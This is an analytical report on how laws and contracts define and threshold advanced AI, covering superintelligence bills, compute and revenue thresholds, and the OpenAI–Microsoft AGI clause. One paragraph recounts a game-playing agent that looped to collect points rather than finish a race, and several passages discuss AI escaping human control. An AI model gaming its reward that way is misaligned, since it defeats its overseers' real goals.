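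The objection is largely right about the wording, but whether that is a reason to reject the bill depends on what the bill is meant to do. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs, which suggests that the sponsors do not mean to ban every capable model. But they do want to stop the most advanced work, and a rule that excluded every existing system would do nothing about the models they describe as dangerous. The sponsors would make a better case by admitting that the precursor clause covers current models and explaining what the owners of those models should do.

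The sponsors' summary offers a partial answer, in which the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A company might keep its model if it could remove the banned capability. That may be feasible for knowledge of nerve agents, which few customers need. Removing the ability to do AI research is much harder, because a model that writes excellent software for a hospital can also write software for training AI. Removing its ability to write software would ruin the product for ordinary programmers.

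The sponsors want to act now because of the danger and the industry's own warnings. Sanders fears a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic, and told reporters that it would be irresponsible to let companies make their products more advanced if their leaders admit they are losing control. Casar argued that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk. In their summary, the sponsors compare the penalties, which include a "corporate death penalty", with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

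Some people who build AI also support a ban on superintelligence. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), they include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. Their statements are evidence that some people inside AI companies share the fear, but they support a ban in general and do not show whether this list of precursors is the right one.

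Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach". The cost example suggests one such approach, in which broader traits, such as deception, would trigger a review, and the outright ban would apply only to abilities that could contribute directly to mass death. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would set up a federal evaluation programme for advanced AI, is closer to a review. Fortune considers the Sanders-Casar bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, so its wording may matter most as a model for later drafters.

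### The British bill

In the same month, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the United Kingdom. The bill comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the risk of extinction from superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links both bills to growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control.

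According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would restrict systems that can seriously damage national security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". This definition is based on potential impact and doesn't compare AI with human intelligence, so it avoids disputes over what counts as "most" tasks. A system that did badly on academic tests would still fall under the ban if it could disable the police.

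The British wording is easier to apply than "the disempowerment of humanity", because a court can identify an authority, its functions and what would stop it from carrying them out. Testers could check, for example, whether a system can shut down a copy of an emergency call centre's network. But the definition could also cover a program that only attacks call centres, which few people would call superintelligent. A legislator who wants to stop such attacks may accept this, but one who wants to deal only with uncontrollable machines would need to add a condition, such as the system being able to keep operating against its operators' wishes.

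"Displace" is the least clear of the five verbs. A tax office that replaces its inspectors with software has displaced human authorities, with the government's consent. The requirement of serious damage to national security should exclude most such cases, but a dispute might arise if the software later proved unreliable and the office had no staff left to take over.

Like the American bill, the British one adds controls on precursors, criminal offences and a duty to seek an international ban. Sobel argues that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control, and compares such AI to a rogue power inside the country's data centres. Pinsent Masons notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law in Britain, because parliamentary time is short and the government seldom supports them.

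### Time gained and certainty lost

Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, and tests in February show that it can take over hospital networks. The company plans to release it in April, and criminals would first use it against a hospital in September. A rule based on potential impact can apply in February, while the company still has the only copy, whereas a rule based on realised harm does not apply until September, when thousands of people may have copies.

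The drawback is that the regulator has to act on a prediction. In the example of the ten systems, an official could truthfully say that each one "could" cause harm, yet nine never would. Their owners could not prove this, because nobody can observe what a banned system would have done. If a regulator wrongly allows a dangerous system, the harm reveals the mistake, but wrongly banning a harmless one looks the same as a ban that worked, since no harm follows in either case. Regulators will therefore learn from experience that a rule is too weak much more readily than that it is too strict.

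A drafter can recover some certainty by combining a general ban with a schedule, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The main clause would forbid systems able to cause a stated kind of serious harm, and the schedule would list tests that count as proof of that ability. One entry might read: "takes control of an unfamiliar copy of a hospital network, without human help, in at least three of twenty attempts". Developers would face prison only over systems that meet a scheduled test, so they would know in advance which systems put them at risk. If a danger arose that no test covered, the regulator could use the main clause to order a temporary stop, which would lapse after six months unless the regulator produced new evidence.

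## Choosing measurable proxies: compute, reach, revenue and use

A regulator cannot test every published model against a schedule of dangerous abilities, so it needs an easier way to decide which models to test. Legislatures that have regulated advanced AI have mostly used measurable quantities, such as the number of operations used in training, the number of users or the developer's revenue. Some look instead at what people use the AI for. None of the laws described here uses the term AGI to set its scope.

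### The European Union's layered test

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Critics called this vague, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 therefore narrowed the definition to models that were trained with at least 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication) and can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

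Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" have heavier duties. They must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs to this group if it has "high impact capabilities", which the act defines as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model also belongs if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

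The act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider of a model above this threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the act's rules on high-risk uses, but the consolidated text of that date marks no change to Article 51, which sets the threshold.

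Because the definition refers to the most advanced models, the standard rises as they improve. A model could therefore stop meeting it after a few years without losing any of its abilities. That suits a regulator who wants to study the newest models, but not one who is worried about a particular capability.

Annex XIII of the act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists what the Commission must consider when it designates a model. The criteria include the number of parameters, training data, computation, kinds of input and output, test results, autonomy, access to tools and reach. The act presumes that a model has a high impact through its reach once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. On a literal reading, a model listed on a large cloud platform could meet that threshold before anyone had used it.

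Reach matters for a different kind of harm, one that builds up from small effects on many people and doesn't require an especially capable model. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, give the example of a chatbot that tends to argue against AI regulation. It might sway a few people slightly, but if millions use it, it could change public debate. Röttger and colleagues think harms of this kind are almost certainly happening already, though reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

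Reach can be defined as the number of people who interact directly with a model, measured by counting those who send more than a set number of requests in a month. The model's provider often can't supply that number alone. A firm whose app runs on someone else's model may have three million users and still appear in the provider's records as one customer, so the firm would have to report too. Surveys would not help much, since people may know that they use ChatGPT but not which model answers them.

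A model has no reach before release, so reach is useless as a warning of dangerous abilities, but it is an acceptable proxy for harms that grow with the number of users. It is less clear whether a popular but mediocre model can fall under the heavier duties in the EU's AI Act. One of the act's recitals treats significant impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, but the act's definition of systemic risk covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models. The provider of such a model would rely on the definition to argue that the heavier duties don't apply.

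### How to count training compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, argue that training compute is currently the most suitable measure for picking out models that deserve scrutiny. It correlates with capability and risk, developers can estimate it early, and outsiders can check it.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, explain two ways to estimate it. A developer can multiply the parameters active at each step by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

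6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold and well under half of the 10^26 that American legislators have chosen. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the shortcut is off by about 6 per cent.

A regulator who does not know the model's design can estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieved and the training time. Meta used 16,384 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, training would have taken about 67 days. A cluster of 100,000 such chips running at the same rate would pass 10^26 operations in 29 days. Estimates from the two methods differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average, which matters only for models near a threshold.

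Agreeing on which operations count is harder. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, and choosing each move took about 540 times as much computation as learning from it. A rule that counted only the learning would have missed over 99 per cent of the total. Erben and colleagues would count any computation that updates the final model or produces training material specific to the model's current state. They would not count the computation used to produce practice questions that other developers could reuse. They also warn that every such definition gives developers a reason to design training that complies with the wording but avoids the count.

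### California and New York add the developer's size

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained on broad data, for a wide range of tasks, with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model must publish certain information when releasing it and report critical safety incidents. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish and follow a plan for dealing with catastrophic risk.

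The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

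This definition describes potential impact, but the law doesn't use it to decide who is covered. A company can tell whether it is covered from its accounts and training records, and only then has to consider catastrophes, so duties can apply before anyone agrees on what harm a model might do. The words "single incident" leave a gap, though. A model that stole $2 million from each of a thousand small firms in separate attacks would cause $2 billion of losses and might never meet the definition.

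In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a Californian AI bill, SB 1047, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, a less demanding bill that he signed a year later, has the same compute threshold of 10^26 operations. His objection applies to it as well, though SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, so it does less harm if it covers the wrong models.

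The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, regardless of their revenue. It also covered some models made by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amendments of early 2026 brought it close to California's law and adopted the same $500 million revenue threshold. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

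A revenue threshold is easy to audit and exempts universities and small firms, but revenue measures sales, and a dangerous laboratory may not have tried to sell anything. Spending on computing power is closer to what the law is meant to regulate.

### Two proposals in Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, uses compute alone to determine which systems it covers. It applies to any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data or the model itself on request. Those that released a system without doing so would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

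The bill also defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long stretches, match or exceed people across most domains or tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that could escape human control. This definition would have all the faults of those discussed earlier if it triggered legal duties, but no developer's duty depends on it, because the bill decides who must cooperate by counting computing operations. The programme would help Congress judge whether AI might reach superintelligence, and propose what the government could do if that seemed likely, including nationalisation.

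The incidents the programme would test for are less well chosen. They include a "significant erosion" of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets, which no laboratory can observe in a model before release. The definition of loss of control includes any behaviour that goes against a system's instructions, so an ordinary software fault might count.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It borrows heavily from California law, including the threshold of 10^26 operations, a similar definition of catastrophic risk and a "large" tier for developers with over $500 million in revenue. It also excludes any developer with revenue of $50 million or less, whatever models it trains. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state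 laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A narrow definition would matter more in this draft than in a state law, because the draft would override some state rules for three years.

In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a revised version of the part on advanced models as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It drops the $50 million floor for frontier developers in general and counts spending as well as revenue. A large developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A very large developer would face outside assessments, and its thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

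A hypothetical start-up shows how much these choices matter. It has raised $5 billion, spent $2 billion of it on computing power for a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations, and sold nothing.

| Rule | The start-up's position |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed to pose systemic risk if it offers the model in the EU |
| SB 53 | A frontier developer, but not a large one |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Covered, because of its spending |
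| Risk Evaluation Act | Covered, if it means the model for commercial use |
| Great American AI Act draft | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act | A frontier developer, but not a large one, because it has no revenue |

The FRONTIER Act's result is hard to justify. The start-up spends $2 billion, twice what the large tier requires, and is exempt only because the bill also requires revenue. Replacing "both" with "either" would cover the start-up, but also small developers that earn $50 million and spend little.

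### "High-impact AI" and a third meaning of impact

Other rules apply based on the decisions that AI affects, regardless of the size of the model or its maker. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, regulates "high-impact AI", defined as systems that may significantly affect or endanger life, physical safety or basic rights in listed fields such as healthcare, drinking water, nuclear facilities, hiring, loans and the assessment of schoolchildren. Since April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget has used the same term for AI whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on, for example, civil rights, access to credit or public safety. Federal agencies must test such AI before they use it, monitor it and give people a way to appeal.

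Impact in these rules means the effect of a particular use on the people concerned, rather than realised impact on society, such as mass unemployment, or the potential impact of a model that could help to cause a disaster. A simple formula that rejects mortgage applications is therefore high-impact AI, while an unreleased model that could attack a power grid may not be if nobody has used it for a listed decision. The EU's term "high-impact capabilities" refers instead to how a model compares with the best ones. If a treaty referred to "high-impact AI" without defining it, each government could apply the meaning in its own law.

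Laws that regulate how AI is used address harms that compute thresholds do not cover. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring program to help select childcare benefit claims for checks, and wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The program was much smaller than any chatbot, so no threshold for training compute would have applied to it.

General-purpose models fit these laws badly, because the same model may help a novelist and rank job applicants, and only the ranking is high-impact. The duties mostly fall on a hospital or employer that can't inspect the model and may not know how its maker trained it. A criminal won't register the use of a model to plan an attack, and a developer that uses the model internally to build a better model isn't making the kind of decision these laws cover, such as whether to approve a loan. The phrase "principal basis" also lets an agency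 argue that an official, not the software, made the decision.

South Korea deals with part of this gap by adding a compute threshold. Developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations have separate duties to assess and reduce risks, whatever people use the systems for.

### How a compute threshold decays

If better methods halve the compute needed for an ability every eight months, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need, after two years:

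10^26 × (1/2)^(24 ÷ 8) = 1.25 × 10^25

Someone could then build an equally capable model with an eighth of the compute, which would be far below the American threshold and just above the European one.

The figure of eight months comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study of models from 2012 to 2023 by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, which gave a range of 5 to 14 months. A 2025 follow-up, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many tests to put models on a common scale. It found faster progress than earlier work did, though the results were broadly consistent. Five months is therefore a better working figure than eight.

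| Time to halve | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Falls below 10^25 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 5.5 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 47 months |
| 8 months | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 27 months |
| 5 months | 1.9 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 17 months |

If the compute needed for a given ability halves every five months, an ability that takes 10^26 operations when a bill is introduced could take fewer than even the EU's threshold of 10^25 within a year and a half. Many bills take longer than that to become law and come into force.

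The threshold can fail faster still if developers improve models after the main training run. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for large recent gains from later training and from giving models more computation while they answer. Computation used while answering adds nothing to the training total, and later training often adds very little. Erben and colleagues describe a small model whose score on a test of school mathematics rose from 45 to 68 per cent with about 2 per cent more computation.

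DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then among the strongest reasoning models, on several mathematics tests. R1's base model uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies 3.3 × 10^24 training operations. If later training took a fifth of the total, as Erben and colleagues report, the total was about 4 × 10^24, less than half the EU's threshold and about a twenty-fifth of the American one.

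The compute used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so more and more models pass any fixed threshold. Erben and colleagues forecast how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at three dates up to August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007. They recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP because the current one would capture too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

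Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall therefore depends on the rule's purpose, and a regulator has no basis for choosing unless the statute states that purpose. A regulator who can examine only the 10 or 20 most advanced models should raise the threshold as training runs grow. But if the aim is to cover every model that could help someone make a pathogen, the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient, even though that brings in many more developers.

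### When a proxy stops serving its purpose

The Institute for Law & AI calls this kind of failure the "governance misspecification problem", which occurs when a legal rule relies unsuccessfully on proxy terms or metrics. The phrase comes from AI safety research. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points instead of winning. It learned to drive in circles collecting points, crashing repeatedly and never finishing the race.

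Legal definitions can cover too little or too much. In 1992 Congress required makers of digital recording equipment to pay royalties, but the law's definition excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives. When MP3 players arrived, a court found that they copied only from hard drives, so their makers owed no royalties. This made the act obsolete within six years. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars covered too much. Its definition included new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal it and start again.

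The closest precedent for a compute threshold is American export control on supercomputers. In 1991 the government restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. Ordinary machines soon caught up, and the government raised the limit six times, to 85 billion by the end of 2000. Although it kept the measure until 2006, no limit on a single machine would have worked by the end of 2000, because buyers could link unrestricted computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers.

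Adjusting a threshold can account for steady progress, but it doesn't help once the proxy no longer tracks the danger. Training compute could stop tracking it if developers got their best results from many models working together, each of which took little compute to train. A law that uses training compute should therefore let the regulator replace the measure as well as adjust the threshold.

### Ways to keep a proxy useful

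A legislature can let someone else update the threshold. The rules examined here differ greatly in how easily that can happen.

| Law or bill | Who can change the compute threshold |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, in either direction, unless Parliament or the member states object |
| SB 53 | The legislature, on yearly advice from a state department |
| Risk Evaluation Act | The energy secretary proposes a new definition, and Congress must approve it |
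| FRONTIER Act | A commerce official, but only upwards |

The EU's arrangement is the most flexible, and the European Commission has said that it could adjust the existing threshold or add others. But this flexibility helps little if it isn't used, and the figure in Article 51 was still 10^25 in July 2026, a year after Erben and colleagues recommended a change.

The Risk Evaluation Act would make each update to the compute threshold depend on Congress, which rarely acts quickly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports in its headline that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026. If the compute needed for an ability halves every five months, a threshold aimed at that ability would be about five times too high after a year's delay.

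The FRONTIER Act requires the official to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and to take advances in efficiency into account. Those advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the official may only raise it. The sponsors may have wanted to reassure small developers that the law would never expand to reach them. If so, the bill should state that aim instead of requiring the official to cover dangerous models without allowing the official to lower the threshold.

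Updates also need to be quick. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia modified two of its chips to stay within the limits. A year later the department banned the modified versions and brought the rule into force in less than a week, without the usual 30-day wait. The Institute for Law & AI cites this as evidence that agencies can move fast when they think national security is at stake. It also recommends regular reviews and a clause stating the rule's purpose. Courts can then interpret the proxy in light of that purpose, and officials are less likely to treat the number as an end in itself.

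Using several criteria makes a rule less dependent on any one of them, but the effect depends on how the drafter joins them. Joining them with "or" catches models that a single criterion would miss, while joining them with "and" lets a model avoid the rule by not meeting any one of them. Annex XIII sets no fixed formula and lets the Commission weigh its criteria together, which makes evasion harder and the outcome less predictable.

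Some of the criteria could measure ability more directly than compute does. A study in the Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes identifying the most advanced models with a simple measure of general capability that combines results from varied benchmarks. This would have identified an efficient model such as R1. But it works only after training, and it gives a developer near the threshold a reason to score badly on purpose.

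A regulator can also designate individual models, as the Commission can under Article 51. Designation suits the rare model that is cheap to train but has a dangerous ability, because a numerical threshold will almost always miss it. However, a developer below every published threshold cannot be sure that it will stay free of the duties, and the regulator has to know about a model before it can act.

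The remaining option is to regulate companies instead of models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A rule might apply to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Financial regulators already supervise a whole bank, including its controls and staff, without waiting for it to sell a particular product. Supervising AI companies this way would cover their security against theft and their use of unreleased models. It would also avoid disputes over when an update creates a new model, which Erben and colleagues expect to become more common.

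SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act keep the compute threshold, although their added test of company size makes them look like company-based rules. A large developer must publish a plan covering its frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations. If the same company trains an equally capable model two years later with a tenth of the computation, the plan need not mention it. The size test therefore exempts small companies but does not extend the law to efficient models from large ones. To cover those models, the law would have to drop the compute threshold for companies above a certain size and make them assess every new model they build or use, perhaps with a short form for the obviously harmless ones.

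A rule based on spending would still miss a small firm that bought, stole or distilled a powerful model. To cover such firms, the law would also need designation, or a duty that applies to anyone whose model has a listed dangerous ability. A large company could try to avoid the rule by moving its research into separate firms, but counting affiliates together, as the American bills do, deals with most of this problem.

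## Deciding who declares the threshold met

Somebody has to decide whether a system has crossed a threshold, and the people who know the system best often stand to gain from a particular answer. The clearest example is a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. Starting in 2019, it made valuable rights depend on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. The companies changed the arrangement several times and dropped AGI from their published terms in April 2026.

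| Date of terms | Test for AGI | Who decided | What depended on it | How outsiders know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The definition in OpenAI's charter | OpenAI's board, reportedly | Microsoft's licence | Companies' outline in 2019, contract shown at a trial in 2026 |
| 2023 | Ability to earn about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI's board, reportedly | Microsoft's licence | Press report |
| October 2025 | Not public | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Research rights, revenue share and cloud exclusivity | Companies' announcement |
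| February 2026 | "Unchanged" | As before | As before | Companies' joint statement |
| April 2026 | None | Nobody | Nothing in the published terms | Companies' announcement |

### A licence that would end at AGI

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, putting in $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover the cost of computing power. The next year, Microsoft obtained exclusive rights to OpenAI's models. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI said this licence would expire once it achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the companies' public wording changed after the 2019 investment.

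According to *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent*, the clause was meant to prevent commercial exploitation or abuse of new AI capabilities. It let OpenAI, which was controlled by a charity, take a large company's money without promising that company its most powerful future system.

The contract became public in the spring of 2026 as an exhibit in a lawsuit. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes its definition of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is almost word for word the definition in OpenAI's charter, so it is just as vague.

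OpenAI's board had the power to declare AGI, which gave the company a possible way out of its contract with Microsoft and a strong position in any renegotiation. Contract law limits this kind of discretion somewhat, because a party normally has to use it in good faith. The board could not have declared a system to be AGI when it clearly was not, but the definition was so loose that Microsoft would have found it hard to prove bad faith in a less obvious case.

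The board also proved easy to change. It dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days, and three of the directors who had opposed him left. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power and had paid only part of a promised $10 billion, then gained an observer seat. A clause naming who decides offers little protection if an interested party can help replace them.

### The $100 billion test

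In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft contained a financial test for AGI. As Willison quotes the report, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. That sum was about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI had given to investors. The companies had not published the test.

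The new test fixed the vagueness of the charter definition by supplying a number, and it also protected Microsoft from an early declaration. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* points out that OpenAI had never made a profit and expected revenue of roughly $4 billion in 2024. Even if all of that had been profit, OpenAI would have needed 25 years at the same rate to earn $100 billion.

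This made sense as a bargain between investors, because Microsoft would keep its access until the technology could pay the return Microsoft had been promised. It did much less to keep powerful AI out of commercial control. A chatbot with modest abilities that earned a profit of $5 a month from each of 500 million subscribers would make $30 billion a year and reach $100 billion after 40 months without improving. A far more powerful system that OpenAI gave away, or used only for its own research, would earn nothing.

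The test is less exact than it looks because the word "ability" makes it a test of potential impact. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the free system would have earned $100 billion at the right price, and nobody could check that without charging that price. The companies could have removed this doubt by requiring audited profits, but the chatbot would still have passed and the free system would still have failed, since profit depends on prices, costs and competition as well as on what a system can do. Profit is a good measure for the Windfall Clause, which exists to share out profits, but the licence was meant to end when the technology became too powerful for one company to own.

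### The expert panel and the end of the clause

By mid-2025 OpenAI and Microsoft were in negotiations that OODA Loop's *OpenAI, Microsoft Rift Hinges on How Smart AI Can Get* called acrimonious, with Microsoft fighting to keep its access to OpenAI's technology after AGI. They announced an agreement in October. Under the published terms (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration.

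The settlement also reduced what was at stake by letting Microsoft keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. Verification would still end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its cloud, and its access to confidential research methods, which would otherwise end in 2030. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early. The panel fixed the most obvious fault in the old arrangement, that OpenAI could free itself from obligations by declaring AGI on its own.

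The announcement did not say who would sit on the panel, who would choose them, what criteria they would apply or whether anyone could appeal. The panel could also only check a declaration that OpenAI had already made. This protected Microsoft against a premature declaration, but nobody had a remedy if OpenAI made one too late or not at all. Two companies dividing revenue can accept that gap, but it would be a serious flaw in a safety law, where the developer's silence is the main danger.

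On 27 February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that the "AGI definition and processes are unchanged". This may have reassured investors, but the public still could not tell whether the definition in force was the charter's, the profit test or some combination.

Two months later the companies replaced the arrangement, and both published the same text describing the new terms (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a total cap. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. Aguilera Briones is more cautious, because the companies did not explain their reasons in the published terms or state there whether the panel still has any function.

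GeekWire cites a report by The Information that the cap is $38 billion. If OpenAI pays 20 per cent of its revenue, as Thurrott reports, it will reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue. If it hasn't reached the cap by the agreed end date, the payments stop then. An accountant can check both conditions, and neither company has to judge whether a system is AGI. The change was well timed for both companies, because Brockman's remark about GPT-6 Astra and AGI came just over four months later and might have started a very expensive dispute under the October terms.

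The companies solved their problem by abandoning the clause's original purpose. The published terms no longer distinguish an exceptionally powerful system from an ordinary one. Other commercial contracts could reasonably copy this approach, since a date and a sum of money are enough to divide revenue, but a safety law cannot, because a date doesn't show when a system has become dangerous.

### Musk's request for a ruling on GPT-4

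In February 2024 Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left its board, asked a Californian state court to decide whether the company had already reached AGI. He was suing OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, mainly for abandoning what he said was an agreement to develop AGI as an open, non-profit project. In *Complaint*, Musk (2024) also alleged that GPT-4 was an AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He wanted the court to declare this and to make the same finding about Q*, which OpenAI was reportedly developing.

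The complaint's evidence was mostly exam results. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and the 99th on a test of verbal reasoning, and got 77 per cent on an exam for advanced sommeliers. Musk also quoted Microsoft researchers who thought GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an "early (yet still incomplete)" AGI.

This evidence fit the complaint's definition of AGI, a machine with "intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human", but it was much weaker under the contract's definition, which was not yet public. Exam marks do not show that a system is highly autonomous or that it outperforms people at most paid work, and GPT-4 could do little without a person prompting it. The researchers had also called it incomplete.

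Musk faced another difficulty, because he accepted in his complaint that OpenAI's board determined when the company had reached AGI for the purposes of the licence. A court would probably have needed to find that the board had misused its discretion before overruling it. Musk had a stronger argument on this point, which was that a board under Microsoft's influence "will have every reason to delay" a finding of AGI, because the finding would end Microsoft's rights. The revenue terms of October 2025, however, gave OpenAI itself a reason to declare AGI sooner. Since a new contract can reverse a developer's bias, a rule has to guard against both early and late declarations.

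OpenAI's *Defendants' Application for Complex Designation* (2024) denied that GPT-4 met even Musk's broad definition of AGI and that any founding agreement existed. It predicted disputes over expert evidence and said that the orders Musk wanted would need continuing court supervision. The court agreed to treat the case as complex, which moved a dismissal hearing to the summer, according to Gazetteer SF's *Elon vs. OpenAI*. Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024 and filed a second one in federal court that August.

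The second suit went to trial in the spring of 2026 on different claims, that OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. After three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The court also dismissed a claim against Microsoft, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

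So no court has decided whether GPT-4 was AGI. The verdict came almost 27 months after the first complaint, and by then OpenAI had released several stronger models.

### A framework for judging a definition and its author

Aguilera Briones's framework, called DAF-AGI and published in June 2026, is meant for someone who has to decide whether a definition is fit for public use. It rates the definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

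- whether it supplies a test on whose result competent people would agree;
- whether it requires breadth, through a range of fields fixed in advance or through tasks the system was not prepared for;
- whether it says if the system must act autonomously (either answer is acceptable, but silence is not);
- whether it states precisely which people, or what other standard, the system has to match;
- whether results remain comparable over time, with any change recorded and applied only to later cases.

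| Definition | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Standard | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Psychometric definition | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

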